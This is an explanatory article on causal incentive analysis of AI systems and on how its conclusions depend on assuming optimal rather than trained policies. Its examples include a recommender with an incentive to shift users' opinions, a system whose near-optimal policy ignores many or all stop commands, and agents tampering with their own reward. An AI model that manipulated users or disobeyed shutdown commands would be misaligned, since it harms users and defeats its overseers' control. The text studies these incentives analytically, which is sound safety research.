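# The optimal-policy assumption in causal incentive analysis of AI systems

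## Causal diagrams, incentives and trained policies

Causal incentive analysis uses a diagram of an AI system and its surroundings to work out what the system has reason to respond to and what it has reason to influence. Researchers at DeepMind, Oxford and Toronto developed it between 2019 and 2021. The diagram, called a causal influence diagram, is a graph whose arrows run from cause to effect and whose nodes include the system's decisions and the utilities that score them. Much of the method's appeal is that an analyst can often read an answer from the graph without inspecting the system's internals or knowing any probabilities. Applications so far include fairness in prediction, off-switches and agents that tamper with their own reward.

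The framework makes up for the missing detail with an assumption about behaviour. A *policy* is a rule that maps what the system observes at a decision to an action, possibly at random. The framework's main definitions concern *optimal* policies, meaning policies that no other policy in the model beats on expected utility (there may be several). The systems that people worry about are produced by training, which may leave flaws in them, and they usually stay fixed afterwards. It is easy to skip the separate question of whether a conclusion about optimal policies also holds for such a system.

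### Reading a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a content recommender as its running example. An algorithm picks posts for a user, and its score comes from clicks. A simplified diagram has three nodes. The post is the decision, clicks are the utility, and the user's opinion after reading the post is an ordinary feature of the environment. One arrow runs from post to opinion, since posts can change minds. Another runs from post to clicks, and a third from opinion to clicks, since what people click on depends on what they think.

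Unlike other arrows, arrows into a decision show what information is available at the moment of choice. If the designers gave the recommender a profile of the user's earlier opinions, the profile would be a fourth node with an arrow into the post. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. A modeller who omits the arrow from post to opinion assumes that posts never change minds, and every later conclusion depends on that assumption.

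The diagram contains no numbers. The modeller adds them by supplying a function for every variable except the decision, plus probabilities for the random factors that the diagram leaves out. The result is a *structural causal influence model*. Many such models fit the same diagram, and a diagram *admits* an incentive when at least one of them produces it. So "this diagram admits an incentive to influence opinion" is a much weaker claim than "this recommender has an incentive to influence opinion", and it can be true even if the recommender's users never change their opinions.

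### Two models with numbers

The first running example is a mouse in a maze. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses it to introduce an algorithm for identifying agents by experiment. The maze is a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and in the left square otherwise. The mouse's utility is 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The diagram is a single chain from choice to position to utility.

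If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese when it goes right and the cheese is there, or when it slips left and the cheese is on the left. The probability of this is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the probability of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30, so the only optimal policy is to choose right every time.

The second example is the recommender, with numbers invented for illustration. It chooses between two posts. A neutral post leaves the user's opinion unchanged and gets a click with probability 0.60, whatever that opinion is. A polarising post gets a click with probability 0.55 if the opinion is unchanged and 0.65 once the post has shifted it. Suppose the post always shifts the opinion. The polarising post then gets, on average, five more clicks per hundred showings than the neutral one, so the optimal policy always shows it.

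### Policies, interventions and counterfactuals

Before anyone chooses a policy, the model has a function for every variable except the decision. The policy supplies the missing function and turns the model into an ordinary *structural causal model*, the standard object of causal reasoning since Judea Pearl's work. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which uses the same framework, states that a diagram's model and a policy together yield one joint probability distribution over all the variables. Two policies give two causal models, so a question such as "how often do opinions shift?" has no answer until someone specifies the policy.

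An *intervention* overrides the way a variable normally gets its value. If we pick the mouse up and set it down in the left square, it finds cheese with probability 0.1 regardless of what it chose. Its choice does not change, because the arrow runs from choice to position. A *soft* intervention replaces the rule that determines a variable without fixing the variable's value. If we scatter grit on the ice so that the mouse moves as it chose with probability 0.95, choosing the right square becomes worth 0.86.

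The same change can also have different effects depending on whether the mouse can adapt its policy to it. Suppose someone moves the cheese, so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1. The expected values of the two choices swap, to 0.30 for right and 0.70 for left. If the mouse learns of the change before it settles on a policy, it goes left. If the change comes afterwards, the mouse keeps going right, for an expected value of only 0.30. Kenton and colleagues call the first a pre-policy intervention and the second a post-policy intervention.

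A *counterfactual* concerns one particular occasion. For example, the mouse might have chosen right but slipped into the left square when the cheese was on the right. To work out whether it would have eaten if it had chosen left, we change only the choice and keep the slip and the cheese's location the same. The mouse would then have slipped into the right square and eaten the cheese. Choosing left would have worked on that occasion, even though it is a much worse policy.

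The framework also relies on nested counterfactuals, such as how often the user would click on the polarising post if their opinion were the one the neutral post would have left them with. No single choice of post produces this situation, because showing the polarising post shifts the user's opinion, but the model still gives a click rate of 0.55. With the shift, the rate is 0.65. The change in opinion therefore accounts for 0.10 of the polarising post's click rate, and without it the post would get fewer clicks than the neutral one.

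### What the four incentive concepts ask

The framework has four concepts, two old and two new. In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt, Fox and colleagues illustrate the old ones with the example of Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to water his lawn.

A variable has *value of information* if the agent could do better by seeing it before deciding. For Mr Jones, the weather forecast and the weather itself both have value of information, although he cannot observe the weather in advance. Whether the newspaper arrived this morning has no value of information for him.

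A variable has *value of control* if the agent could do better by also deciding how that variable behaves. Mr Jones would gain from controlling the weather, and also from controlling the forecast, since he could make it more accurate. Both therefore have value of control, even though he has no power over either.

The two newer concepts describe more closely what a policy does. A *response incentive* concerns which changes in the environment the decision reacts to once the policy is in place. Everitt and colleagues (2021) give the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their hypothetical cohort, race affects which school a student attends and the school affects the grades, so an optimal predictor's output would change under an intervention on race, even though race is not an input. There is no response incentive on gender, which is an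 input but does not affect the grades. Designers sometimes want a response incentive, most obviously on a shutdown button.

An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if its decision affects utility *through* that variable. The working group's post illustrates this by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through the variable and one that affects it by every other route. The incentive exists if changing the first copy changes utility. In the recommender example, this is the nested counterfactual again. With the polarising post held fixed in the second copy, changing the first copy switches the opinion between shifted and unshifted, which moves the click rate between 0.65 and 0.55, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on opinion.

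The concept deliberately excludes side effects. If the polarising post also kept users awake, but sleep had no effect on clicks, there would be no instrumental control incentive on sleep, however badly people slept. So "no incentive" does not mean "no effect", even when the policy is optimal.

### From 2019 to 2021

Decision analysts developed value of information in the 1960s and influence diagrams in the 1980s to help people make good decisions. The newer work uses these tools to predict what a machine trained to optimise an objective will do.

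In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) made the first systematic attempt to read an agent's incentives from a causal diagram, for settings with a single decision. They defined an *observation incentive* and an *intervention incentive* and showed how to identify both from the graph. One example was a question-answering system that is rewarded for being right. Because people act on its answers, it has an incentive to influence the world so that its answers come true, for instance by predicting a bankruptcy that the prediction itself causes.

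The intervention incentive, however, could apply to things the agent has no means of affecting, which the 2019 paper compares to wishing that gravity were weaker. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) moved the focus to the policy the agent would actually choose. It defined the response incentive and a *control incentive*, which covers only variables downstream of the decision. The 2021 paper combined the two lines of work and renamed most of the concepts. The observation incentive became value of information, the intervention incentive became value of control, and the control incentive became the instrumental control incentive.

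These papers state their assumption about behaviour openly. The 2019 paper lists it as a limitation: "a perfect rationality assumption is implicit throughout our work". It adds that the assumption is almost always unrealistic, but defends it on the grounds that rational behaviour is the limit which increasing intelligence approaches, and so gives a clue to what an agent strives towards. The 2020 paper presents the assumption as a strength, because the analysis does not depend on the agent's architecture and relies instead on the agent "being sufficiently capable of attaining utility". The definitions require optimal behaviour, which is a stricter condition than that wording suggests.

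Later descriptions of the results tend to omit the qualification. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a proposal for long-lived personal assistants, sums up the 2021 analysis by saying that, given a causal graph, "it tells us what the agent is incentivized to do". That is accurate if the reader knows that "incentivized" is a technical term about optimal policies, but other readers will take it as a prediction of how the assistant on their phone will behave. The working group's own post is more careful. It describes incentives as some of the forces that shape behaviour, and a footnote names others, including limits on computation and the choice of learning algorithm.

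### Regret and the trained policy

The *regret* of a policy is the expected utility of an optimal policy minus the policy's own expected utility, so an optimal policy has regret zero. For a mouse that chooses right with probability *r*, expected utility is 0.30 + 0.40*r* and regret is 0.40(1 − *r*).

| Model | Policy | Expected utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Always right | 0.70 | 0 |
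| Maze | Right half the time | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Maze | Always left | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Recommender (invented numbers) | Always polarising | 0.65 | 0 |
| Recommender (invented numbers) | Always neutral | 0.60 | 0.05 |

A policy's regret depends on the model in which it is evaluated. If the cheese is moved to the left after the mouse has settled on going right, the mouse's regret rises from 0 to 0.40, although the mouse has not changed. Some recent results use regret to relax the optimality assumption. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, restates a theorem by Richens and Everitt for agents whose regret stays below a chosen bound, with perfect optimality as the special case where the bound is zero.

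A *trained policy* is the policy that a training run produced, whether or not it is optimal. It usually stays fixed after training, so it fits awkwardly into a theory of agents who choose. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermostat. If the heater were replaced with a device that cools the room, the thermostat would carry on as before and make things worse, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only when it is considered together with the process that created it. They apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward, because the training process adapts to how actions influence the world but the resulting policy generally does not.

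An analyst might tell the recommender's designer that the system has an incentive to influence users' opinions. With the invented numbers, the analyst is right, since the only optimal policy shows the polarising post because doing so shifts opinion. But training may have stopped at a policy that always shows the neutral post, which loses only five clicks in a hundred and shifts nobody's opinion.

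In response to the report, the designer adopts a remedy from the 2021 paper and rewards the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. The polarising post now scores 0.55 and the neutral one 0.60, the system gains no reward from changing opinions, and the analyst reports that the incentive is gone. But perhaps nobody has retrained the deployed model since the change, or the new training run did not reach the optimal policy, and the model still shows the polarising post to some users, whose opinions shift as before. Both reports were true of the decision problem, but the designer still has to work out what they imply about the policy that is running.

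## Where the optimal policy enters each definition

How much the designer can conclude from the analyst's two reports depends on the exact definition used. Value of information and value of control compare the best scores attainable in two versions of a decision problem. Response incentives and instrumental control incentives are claims about every optimal policy, so a single exception makes them false. A problem can therefore have no response incentive even though most of its optimal policies respond.

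Everitt and colleagues state all four definitions for models with a single decision. These models cover supervised learning, and also reinforcement learning if choosing a whole policy counts as one decision. EU(π) denotes the expected utility of a policy π.

### Value of information

The definition starts from variables that the system already observes. An observation X is *material* if removing its arrow into the decision lowers the best attainable score:

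**max over policies** of EU(π) without the arrow < **max over policies** of EU(π) with the arrow

A variable that the system does not observe has value of information if adding an arrow from it to the decision would make it material. The definition excludes variables downstream of the decision, since the new arrow would create a cycle.

In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) measures the value of information as the difference between the best expected payoff with an observation and the best without it. He illustrates this with a game in which a player earns 1 for correctly guessing how a fair coin has landed. The best policy earns 0.5 on average if the player can't see the coin and 1 if they can, so seeing the coin has a value of 0.5. A player who always says heads averages 0.5 either way, but the value of information in their game is still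 0.5 because it is calculated from the best possible policies.

The graphical criterion uses *d-separation*, a standard test of whether a set of known variables blocks every path between two others. A known variable blocks a path that runs straight through it or branches out from it. A path is also blocked where two of its arrows meet at a variable, unless that variable or something downstream of it is known. An observation is *nonrequisite* if the decision and the other observations d-separate it from every utility downstream of the decision, and *requisite* otherwise. A diagram admits value of information for X if and only if X is requisite when the diagram includes an arrow from X to the decision.

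In the university example, arrows run from race to high school, from high school to education, and from education to the student's grade. The utility is accuracy, which depends on the grade and the predicted grade. The predictor takes high school and gender as inputs.

High school is requisite because it connects to accuracy through education and grade, neither of which is known. Gender is nonrequisite. Its only arrow goes into the prediction, and the path from there directly to accuracy is blocked because the prediction is known. Knowing the prediction opens another path, since the arrows from gender and high school meet there, but that path runs through high school, which is also known and blocks it. Race, which the predictor does not see, has no value of information either, because its only connection to the grade runs through high school. Education and grade both admit value of information.

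The 2021 paper's full recommender diagram includes two nodes omitted from the simplified version, the user's original opinions and the model of them that the recommender observes. Both nodes admit value of information because the original opinions help determine what the user thinks when deciding whether to click.

Everitt and colleagues show that the criterion never wrongly rules a variable out by proving that every single-decision model has an optimal policy that uses only requisite observations. They take any optimal policy, pick one possible value for the nonrequisite observations, and build a new policy that always acts as if those observations had that value. The new policy performs as well as the original. So when a variable has no value of information, at least one optimal policy ignores it, but the proof does not establish whether the others do.

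### Response incentives

A policy *responds* to X if some intervention on X would change the decision on some occasion. Formally, Dₓ(ε) ≠ D(ε) for some value x and some setting ε of the model's random factors, where D is the decision without the intervention and Dₓ is the decision when X is set to x. X has a response incentive if **every optimal policy** responds to X.

The criterion uses the *minimal reduction* of the diagram, which is the diagram without the arrows into the decision from nonrequisite observations. The diagram admits a response incentive on X if and only if the minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to the decision. In the university example, the reduction removes the arrow from gender but keeps the path from race through high school to the prediction, so the diagram admits a response incentive on race and high school but not on gender. In the recommender example,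 the diagram admits a response incentive on the model of the user's opinions and on the original opinions the model is based on, but not on the influenced opinions, which have no directed path to the choice of post.

The proof that the criterion is sound reuses the optimal policy that depends only on requisite observations. If the minimal reduction has no path from X to the decision, X cannot affect that policy's choices, so at least one optimal policy does not respond to X, which is enough for the proof.

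Other optimal policies may well respond to gender. Suppose students from one school are equally likely to get a 6 or a 7, and the predictor scores a point for each correct prediction. Predicting 6 for the women and 7 for the men is as accurate as any other rule. Or suppose the application form has a gender code that no applicant in the model uses. Predictions for that code do not affect expected accuracy, so an optimal policy can predict anything for it, and an intervention that set gender to that code could change the prediction.

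A trained predictor need not be optimal, so it might also have learned a chance correlation between gender and grades. All of this is consistent with an analyst's report of no response incentive on gender. The unused code is the most worrying case in practice, because training gives no feedback on it and a test on similar data would not reveal the problem.

If the full diagram, before any deletions, has no path from X to the decision, we can draw the stronger conclusion that no policy, however badly trained, can respond to X. Everitt and colleagues propose removing the predictor's access to high school, which cuts every path from race to the prediction but leaves the arrow from gender. Without high school, the predictor in this small diagram has no useful input, so predicting the same grade for everyone is optimal. A trained predictor could still vary its predictions with gender, its only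 remaining input.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives an example where the three possibilities occur in one diagram. A system estimates a driver's accident risk from marital status and home address. Age affects accidents but has no path to the estimate, so no policy can respond to it. Marital status is an input but has no bearing on accidents, so some optimal policy ignores it. Race affects where people live, and address affects how many accidents get recorded, so the diagram admits a response incentive on race.

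The definition of a response incentive requires only that the decision change, not that it change in a particular way. The model that Everitt and colleagues build to prove their criterion complete is an example. In its simplest form, a system sees a signal light that shows how a coin landed, and it earns utility by matching the coin. The light depends on a switch that is always on. If someone turned the switch off, the light would go dark and the system could no longer match the coin every time. Its decision would therefore change on some occasions, which gives the switch a response incentive. But the light is never dark in the unaltered model, whatever the policy, so optimality does not constrain what the system does when it sees a dark light.

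A response incentive is supposed to be desirable for a shutdown button, but it doesn't guarantee that the system shuts down. A policy that speeds up when someone presses the button also responds to it. Carey's thesis therefore defines *obedience* as a separate condition, which requires the system to shut down with probability 1 if someone sets the instruction to "shut down".

### The link to counterfactual fairness

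Counterfactual fairness is a criterion due to Kusner and colleagues. A policy is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute such as race if changing a person's race, and letting the change work through everything that race affects, would leave the probability of each decision the same. For any observations o, actual attribute a and alternative attribute a′:

Pr(D would be d under a′ | o, a) = Pr(D = d | o, a)

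Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. Carey and colleagues had stated the same result in a form that is harder to misread: at least one optimal policy is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute if and only if the attribute has no response incentive.

One half of the proof shows that an optimal policy is fair if it does not respond to the attribute, because changing the attribute never changes its decision. The other half is harder because a fair policy can still respond. In the school example, where a 6 and a 7 are equally likely, a policy could toss a coin and give women a 6 on heads and a 7 on tails, and do the reverse for men. Everyone has an even chance of each prediction, which is all that counterfactual fairness requires, but changing a student's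 gender would reverse the prediction for a given toss. Everitt and colleagues replace such a policy with one that puts the possible decisions in a fixed order and always takes the first one that the random policy might have taken. The new policy is still optimal and does not respond to the attribute.

For a designer, the theorem mainly shows whether fairness requires giving up accuracy. If race has a response incentive, every counterfactually fair predictor falls short of the best attainable accuracy, so training that rewards accuracy alone works against fairness. Without a response incentive, a fair predictor can be as accurate as any other, but the objective does not favour it, and training may settle on an unfair policy that is just as accurate or slightly less so. Carey and colleagues consider it a strength of the approach that it assesses a whole training regime rather than individual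 trained models. The theorem supports that use only to the extent that training gets close to an optimum, and even then, if fair and unfair policies are equally accurate, it can leave open which kind training will produce.

Value of information is a poor substitute for this test. In the original university diagram, race has no value of information because the predictor already sees high school, but the diagram admits a response incentive on race. If the predictor loses access to high school, knowing a student's race would help, but no policy can respond to race.

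Researchers also disagree about whether every response to race is unfair. Carey and colleagues report an objection from Kilbertus and colleagues that counterfactual fairness is too strict when race affects the decision through a legitimate consideration. On those grounds, someone might defend using home address to judge accident risk. The response incentive criterion cannot settle this disagreement because it does not distinguish acceptable paths from unacceptable ones.

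### Value of control

A variable X has value of control if the system could do better by also choosing the function that determines X. If g is the new function,

**max over policies** of EU(π) < **max over policies and functions g** of EU(π, g)

A diagram admits value of control for X if and only if the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility. In the university example, race, high school, education and grade qualify. Gender does not, because its only path to accuracy includes the arrow that the minimal reduction deletes. In the recommender example, every node except the decision qualifies, including the user's original opinions, which the recommender cannot change.

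Value of control again compares the best attainable scores. A trained predictor that is accurate for men and poor for women would score higher if all the applicants were men. Gender still has no value of control, because an optimal predictor would gain nothing from the change. The absence of value of control guarantees that no policy, combined with any new way of determining gender, can beat the present optimum.

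In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues write informally of what an agent "wants to know and what it wants to control". If the phrase is read as a description of a trained system, it implies more than these two definitions do. They give the system an extra input or an extra power, then assume that the system uses it as well as possible.

### Instrumental control incentives

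The instrumental control incentive uses the nested counterfactual that Everitt and colleagues applied to the recommender. Let d be an alternative decision. There is an incentive on X in a given context (a particular set of observed values) if, **for all optimal policies**,

E[U with X as it would be under d | context] ≠ E[U | context]

The 2021 wording leaves it unclear whether the same d has to work for every optimal policy. Carey and colleagues state explicitly that it does not. For each optimal policy, there must be some context that can occur and some alternative decision that makes a difference. Their reading is the sensible one when policies tie. If a recommender has only two posts and both are optimal, the alternative to each is the other, so no single d could work for both.

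By the graphical criterion, a diagram admits this incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility. In the university example, only accuracy qualifies, because the predictor's output affects nothing else. In the recommender example, the influenced opinions and the clicks qualify.

Everitt and colleagues' proof that only variables on a path from the decision to utility can qualify does not depend on optimality. It covers any policy in any model that fits the diagram. If no such path runs through X, then either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect utility. In both cases, replacing X with the value it would have had under another decision leaves utility unchanged for every setting of the random factors. The "no path" conclusion therefore applies to trained policies as well as optimal ones, provided the diagram has not left out a route,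 such as one that runs through the way the system was trained.

A policy may change X even when there is no incentive to control X. If the decision cannot affect X, no policy changes X. But if the decision can affect X and X does not affect utility, a policy may change X by any amount. The redesigned recommender, which is rewarded for predicted clicks, is an example of the second case. Carey and colleagues also warn that an incentive to control a proxy for opinion may lead to the same decisions as an incentive to control opinion itself.

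When the path does exist, it again matters whether the policy is optimal. The recommendation problem has the incentive, but a policy that always shows the neutral post does not reveal it, because users click on that post at the same rate whatever they think.

The inequality also covers effects that reduce utility. For example, a recommender might choose between a funny post that keeps people up late and a dull one that lets them sleep. Rested users click the funny post with probability 0.70 and tired users with probability 0.66, while the dull post is clicked with probability 0.60. Showing the funny post is optimal, and utility would rise from 0.66 to 0.70 if the user were as rested as the dull post would have left them. The definition therefore gives an instrumental control incentive on tiredness, although the recommender would do better if its posts tired nobody. Everitt and colleagues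 acknowledge that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' earlier notion of intention is more refined in this respect, because it picks out only the variables that determine what the optimal policy does.

### Impact incentives

Carey's thesis contains an extended version of the 2021 paper. The main addition is the *impact incentive*, which covers the side effects that instrumental control incentives leave out. The analyst chooses a baseline policy, a distance measure and a threshold. There is an impact incentive on X if **every optimal policy** moves X further than the threshold from where the baseline policy would have left it. As printed, the definition applies only to variables that are not downstream of the decision. This must be a slip, because a decision cannot move such variables and the accompanying criterion requires X to be downstream.

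By that criterion, a diagram admits an impact incentive on X if and only if X and some utility are both downstream of the decision, even if there is no path from X to the utility. The redesigned recommender meets this criterion for influenced opinions because posts affect both opinions and predicted clicks. If users with their original opinions would click the polarising post with probability 0.62 and the neutral one with probability 0.60, the optimal policy shows the polarising post, and opinions shift. Compared with a baseline of always showing the neutral post, there is an impact incentive on opinions but no instrumental control incentive.

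The proof that the criterion is sound has two cases, and the first is more useful to someone with a trained system. If X is not downstream of the decision, no policy affects it. If no utility is downstream of the decision, all policies are optimal, including the baseline policy, which by definition has no impact compared with itself. So not every optimal policy has an impact, but policies other than the baseline may still change X a lot.

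One way to limit the impact is to penalise the system for moving X away from its baseline. Carey points out that this penalty creates an instrumental control incentive on X, because utility then depends on keeping X at its baseline. An analyst who treats every such incentive as a fault would object to the safeguard.

### From the diagram to the system

The completeness proofs use very simple models to show that a diagram admits an incentive. For instrumental control incentives, Everitt and colleagues choose a path from the decision through X to a utility, let each variable on the path copy the one before it, and set everything else to zero. This model has the incentive, so no criterion based on the graph alone could rule out the incentive.

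Carey writes that the criteria can definitively rule out an incentive, but otherwise show only that it is compatible with the graph. He adds that it is not yet established how often compatible models actually have the incentive. The graph also does not show how strong an incentive is.

A particular model can lack an incentive that its diagram allows if some of its inputs are redundant. Suppose the university's predictor receives each school's name and postcode, either of which identifies the school. An optimal predictor can use the name and ignore the postcode, or vice versa, so neither input has a response incentive by itself. But every optimal predictor has to use at least one of them, so under Carey's revised definitions, which apply to sets of variables, the pair has a response incentive that an analyst would miss by checking one input at a time.

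Whether a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive can also depend on what the modeller counts as the agent. Carey gives an example, which he credits to Paul Christiano, of a system that uses Q-learning. The system estimates how much reward each action will bring in each state, then picks the action with the highest estimate. If the diagram shows an agent choosing actions to maximise reward, the next state lies on the path to reward, and the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on that state. If the agent is only the component that picks the highest estimate, the effect on the next state becomes a side effect and the incentive disappears. The system is physically the same in both diagrams, and Carey notes that any harmful influence on the next state may still be finely tuned to the system's objective.

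When a system makes several decisions, its incentive at one depends on what it does at the others. Carey's example is a lock that opens with the combination 9, 9. The system has an instrumental control incentive on the second digit if it enters 9 first, but not if it enters 8, because the second digit then makes no difference. Carey therefore distinguishes incentives that exist when the other decisions follow an optimal policy from those that exist whatever the other decisions are. The second, stricter version assumes optimality only at the decision under study. Carey also shows that if the single-decision criterion rules out an incentive when the other decisions are treated as ordinary variables, no multi-decision version of that incentive can arise.

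### What each finding implies

In the table, "present" means that a filled-in model has the incentive, and "absent" means that the graphical criterion rules it out.

| Finding about X | All optimal policies | Some optimal policy | An arbitrary policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information present | Would respond to X if they could see it | Same | May ignore X even if it can see it |
| Value of information absent | Score no higher for seeing X, but may respond to it | Ignores X even if it can see it | May respond to X, but cannot beat the best policy that does not see it |
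| Response incentive present | Respond to X in some way, on some occasion | Same | May not respond |
| Response incentive absent | May respond | Does not respond | May respond, unless the full diagram has no path from X to the decision |
| Value of control present | Score less than the best policy with control of X | Same | Same |
| Value of control absent | Already score as much as control of X would allow | Same | Its score may change if X changes, but cannot exceed the present optimum |
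| Instrumental control incentive present | Affect utility through X | Same | May not affect utility through X |
| Instrumental control incentive absent | Cannot affect utility through X | Same | Same, but it may change X if the decision can reach X |
| Impact incentive present | Move X beyond the threshold | Same | May leave X at the baseline |
| Impact incentive absent | May move X, unless the decision cannot reach it | Leaves X at the baseline | May move X, unless the decision cannot reach it |

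## What happens to the conclusions when the policy is not optimal

Few trained systems are exactly optimal, and whether a conclusion still holds for a slightly suboptimal policy depends on numbers that are not in the diagram. The arithmetic below is illustrative and does not come from the papers discussed.

### How much regret a response incentive tolerates

Suppose an operator sends a system a stop command in 2% of episodes. The system sees the command and either stops or carries on. In each episode, it earns 1 if it stops when told to or carries on when not, and 0 otherwise. The only optimal policy always chooses correctly and earns 1 on average. The best policy that ignores the command always carries on and earns 0.98 on average. So the command has a response incentive, and any policy that averages more than 0.98 must respond to it, even if it is not optimal.

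But a policy can respond to the command and still disobey it much of the time:

| Policy | Expected utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys every command, never stops otherwise | 1.00 | 0 |
| Obeys half the commands, never stops otherwise | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Obeys no commands, never stops otherwise | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Obeys every command, also stops in about 2% of other episodes | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The two policies with an average score of 0.98 differ greatly in how safe they are. If a policy disobeys a fraction *q* of commands and stops needlessly in a fraction *s* of the other episodes, its regret is 0.02*q* + 0.98*s*. We can be sure from the score alone that it obeys at least 95% of commands only if its regret is at most 0.001.

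We can define the *regret margin* of a response incentive on a variable as the expected utility of an optimal policy minus that of the best policy that does not respond to the variable. Every policy whose regret is below the margin responds to the variable, and at least one policy whose regret equals the margin does not. The incentive exists exactly when the margin is above zero, so it exists with a margin of one in a million as well as with a margin of a half.

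In simple cases, the margin is implicit in the test that Everitt and colleagues use for a material observation. When the variable affects none of the system's other observations, the margin equals the drop in the best attainable score when the system can no longer observe the variable. Otherwise the two can differ. If the stop command also lights a lamp that the system can observe, hiding the command doesn't lower the best attainable score, because the lamp carries the same information. But a policy that responds to neither the command nor the lamp still cannot score more than 0.98, so the margin is still 0.02.

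The graph does not show how much regret a policy incurs by ignoring stop commands. The same three nodes and arrows describe a system that receives a stop command in 20% of episodes and one that receives it in one episode in a million. In the first system, a policy with regret 0.01 disobeys at most 5% of commands. In the second, a policy that ignores every command has a regret of 0.000001, which no ordinary test of average performance would detect.

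A designer can widen the margin by sending more commands during training or by raising the reward for obeying them. If obeying earned 10 instead of 1, the margin at a 2% command rate would rise from 0.02 to 0.20. Neither change helps with commands that never occur in training. As with the unused gender code, even a policy with zero regret might obey or ignore those commands.

The same reasoning applies when designers want a system *not* to respond to something. Suppose the best possible grade predictor is correct for 71% of applicants, and the best one that does not respond to race is correct for 70%. A trained predictor that is correct for 70.5% must respond to race. One that is correct for 69% may or may not respond to race, and its lower accuracy is no evidence that it doesn't.

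### The control condition in the recommender

The recommender's only optimal policy meets the condition for an instrumental control incentive on opinion, because its click rate would fall from 0.65 to 0.55 if users had the opinion the neutral post leaves them with. A policy that always shows the neutral post has a regret of 0.05 and does not meet the condition, because its click rate is 0.60 whatever users think.

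Between these extremes, a policy might show the polarising post with probability *r*. Its regret is 0.05(1 − *r*), and resetting the opinion to what it would have been after the neutral post lowers the click rate by 0.10*r*. Every policy with regret below 0.05 therefore meets the condition to some extent. With regret 0.01, for example, *r* is 0.8 and the effect through opinion is 0.08. In this model, the analyst's conclusion still holds for policies that are close to optimal, and weakens gradually as regret increases.

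However, the condition counts any difference, no matter how small. A policy that shows the polarising post to one user in a thousand meets it by a difference of 0.0001. The neutral policy never shifts anyone's opinion, but it would also meet the condition if users with shifted opinions clicked the neutral post with probability 0.601 instead of 0.600. That change would hardly affect the result for the optimal policy.

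### A mouse that flips a coin

A mouse in the icy maze that flips a coin to choose its direction finds the cheese with probability 0.50. If its position were the one that choosing right would have given it, the probability would be 0.70. Because these probabilities differ, the mouse meets the condition for an instrumental control incentive on its position, although it isn't pursuing anything. A mouse that always goes left, away from where the cheese usually is, meets the condition by a wider gap, since the same change in position would raise its probability from 0.30 to 0.70. For the optimal mouse, which always goes right, the gap is the same size in the other direction. Giving it the position that choosing left would have produced would lower its probability from 0.70 to 0.30.

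Every policy in the maze meets the condition. If a mouse goes right with probability *r*, its score differs from the score from the "left" position by 0.40*r* and from the score from the "right" position by 0.40(1 − *r*), and these two differences can't both be zero.

Everitt and colleagues note that their concept corresponds to what Pearl calls a *natural indirect effect* under every optimal policy. This is the part of a decision's effect on utility that passes through a given variable. Without the optimality assumption, the effect describes how the maze turns choices into cheese. An optimal policy's choices depend on how the maze does this, because they must yield as much cheese as possible, while choices made by flipping a coin do not.

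Deleting the word "optimal" from the definition of an incentive does not give a usable concept for trained policies. If the condition had to hold for *every* policy, the recommender would lose its incentive to control opinion, because the neutral policy does not meet it, while the mouse in the maze would keep its incentive to control its position. If the condition had to hold only for the policy that training produced, a coin-flipping mouse would have an incentive to control its position.

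Counting only effects that raise utility would exclude the mouse that always goes left. But it would still include a clockwork mouse built to turn right, which would keep turning right if someone moved the cheese. To tell the clockwork mouse from one that wants cheese, we need to know how the mouse's behaviour depends on the environment or the goal. Goal-directedness scores are meant to measure this.

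A tester can check whether a trained policy *responds* to a variable, even if the policy is not optimal, by changing the variable and watching the decision. The result describes the policy's behaviour but does not show that the objective rewards it.

Value of information is harder to extend to non-optimal policies, because it compares a system that has an observation with one that does not. In the working group's post, Everitt and colleagues say the measure makes sense only if Mr Jones adapts appropriately to each situation. A frozen policy doesn't adapt, so it can't use a new input, and if an old one is removed, someone has to choose what replaces it.

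A natural compromise would be to replace "every optimal policy" with "every policy whose regret is at most δ". This works well for response incentives, where the modified condition holds exactly when δ is below the regret margin. It is less satisfactory for instrumental control incentives. The modified condition holds in the recommender for any δ below 0.05, but it holds in the maze for any δ, including 0.20, the regret of the coin-flipping mouse. Someone would still have to decide how much regret a policy can have while its behaviour still counts as purposeful.

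A limited search of preprints found no published version of these incentives for near-optimal policies, though one may exist in a thesis or a forum post. Theorems that allow some regret, such as Richens and Everitt's, address what an agent must have learned about its environment. Recent work in the same framework also assumes optimality. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, whose authors include Everitt and Richens, defines a "robustly capable" agent as one whose policy is optimal under every change to the environment's distribution.

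### Ties and sudden changes in the optimum

If the neutral post's click rate rose from 0.60 to 0.65, both posts would be optimal. A policy that always shows the neutral post doesn't affect clicks through opinion, so the recommender would no longer have an instrumental control incentive on opinion. At a click rate of 0.649, it would still have one. Whether the analyst reports an incentive on opinion can therefore depend on a difference of 0.001 in the click rate of a post that doesn't affect opinions.

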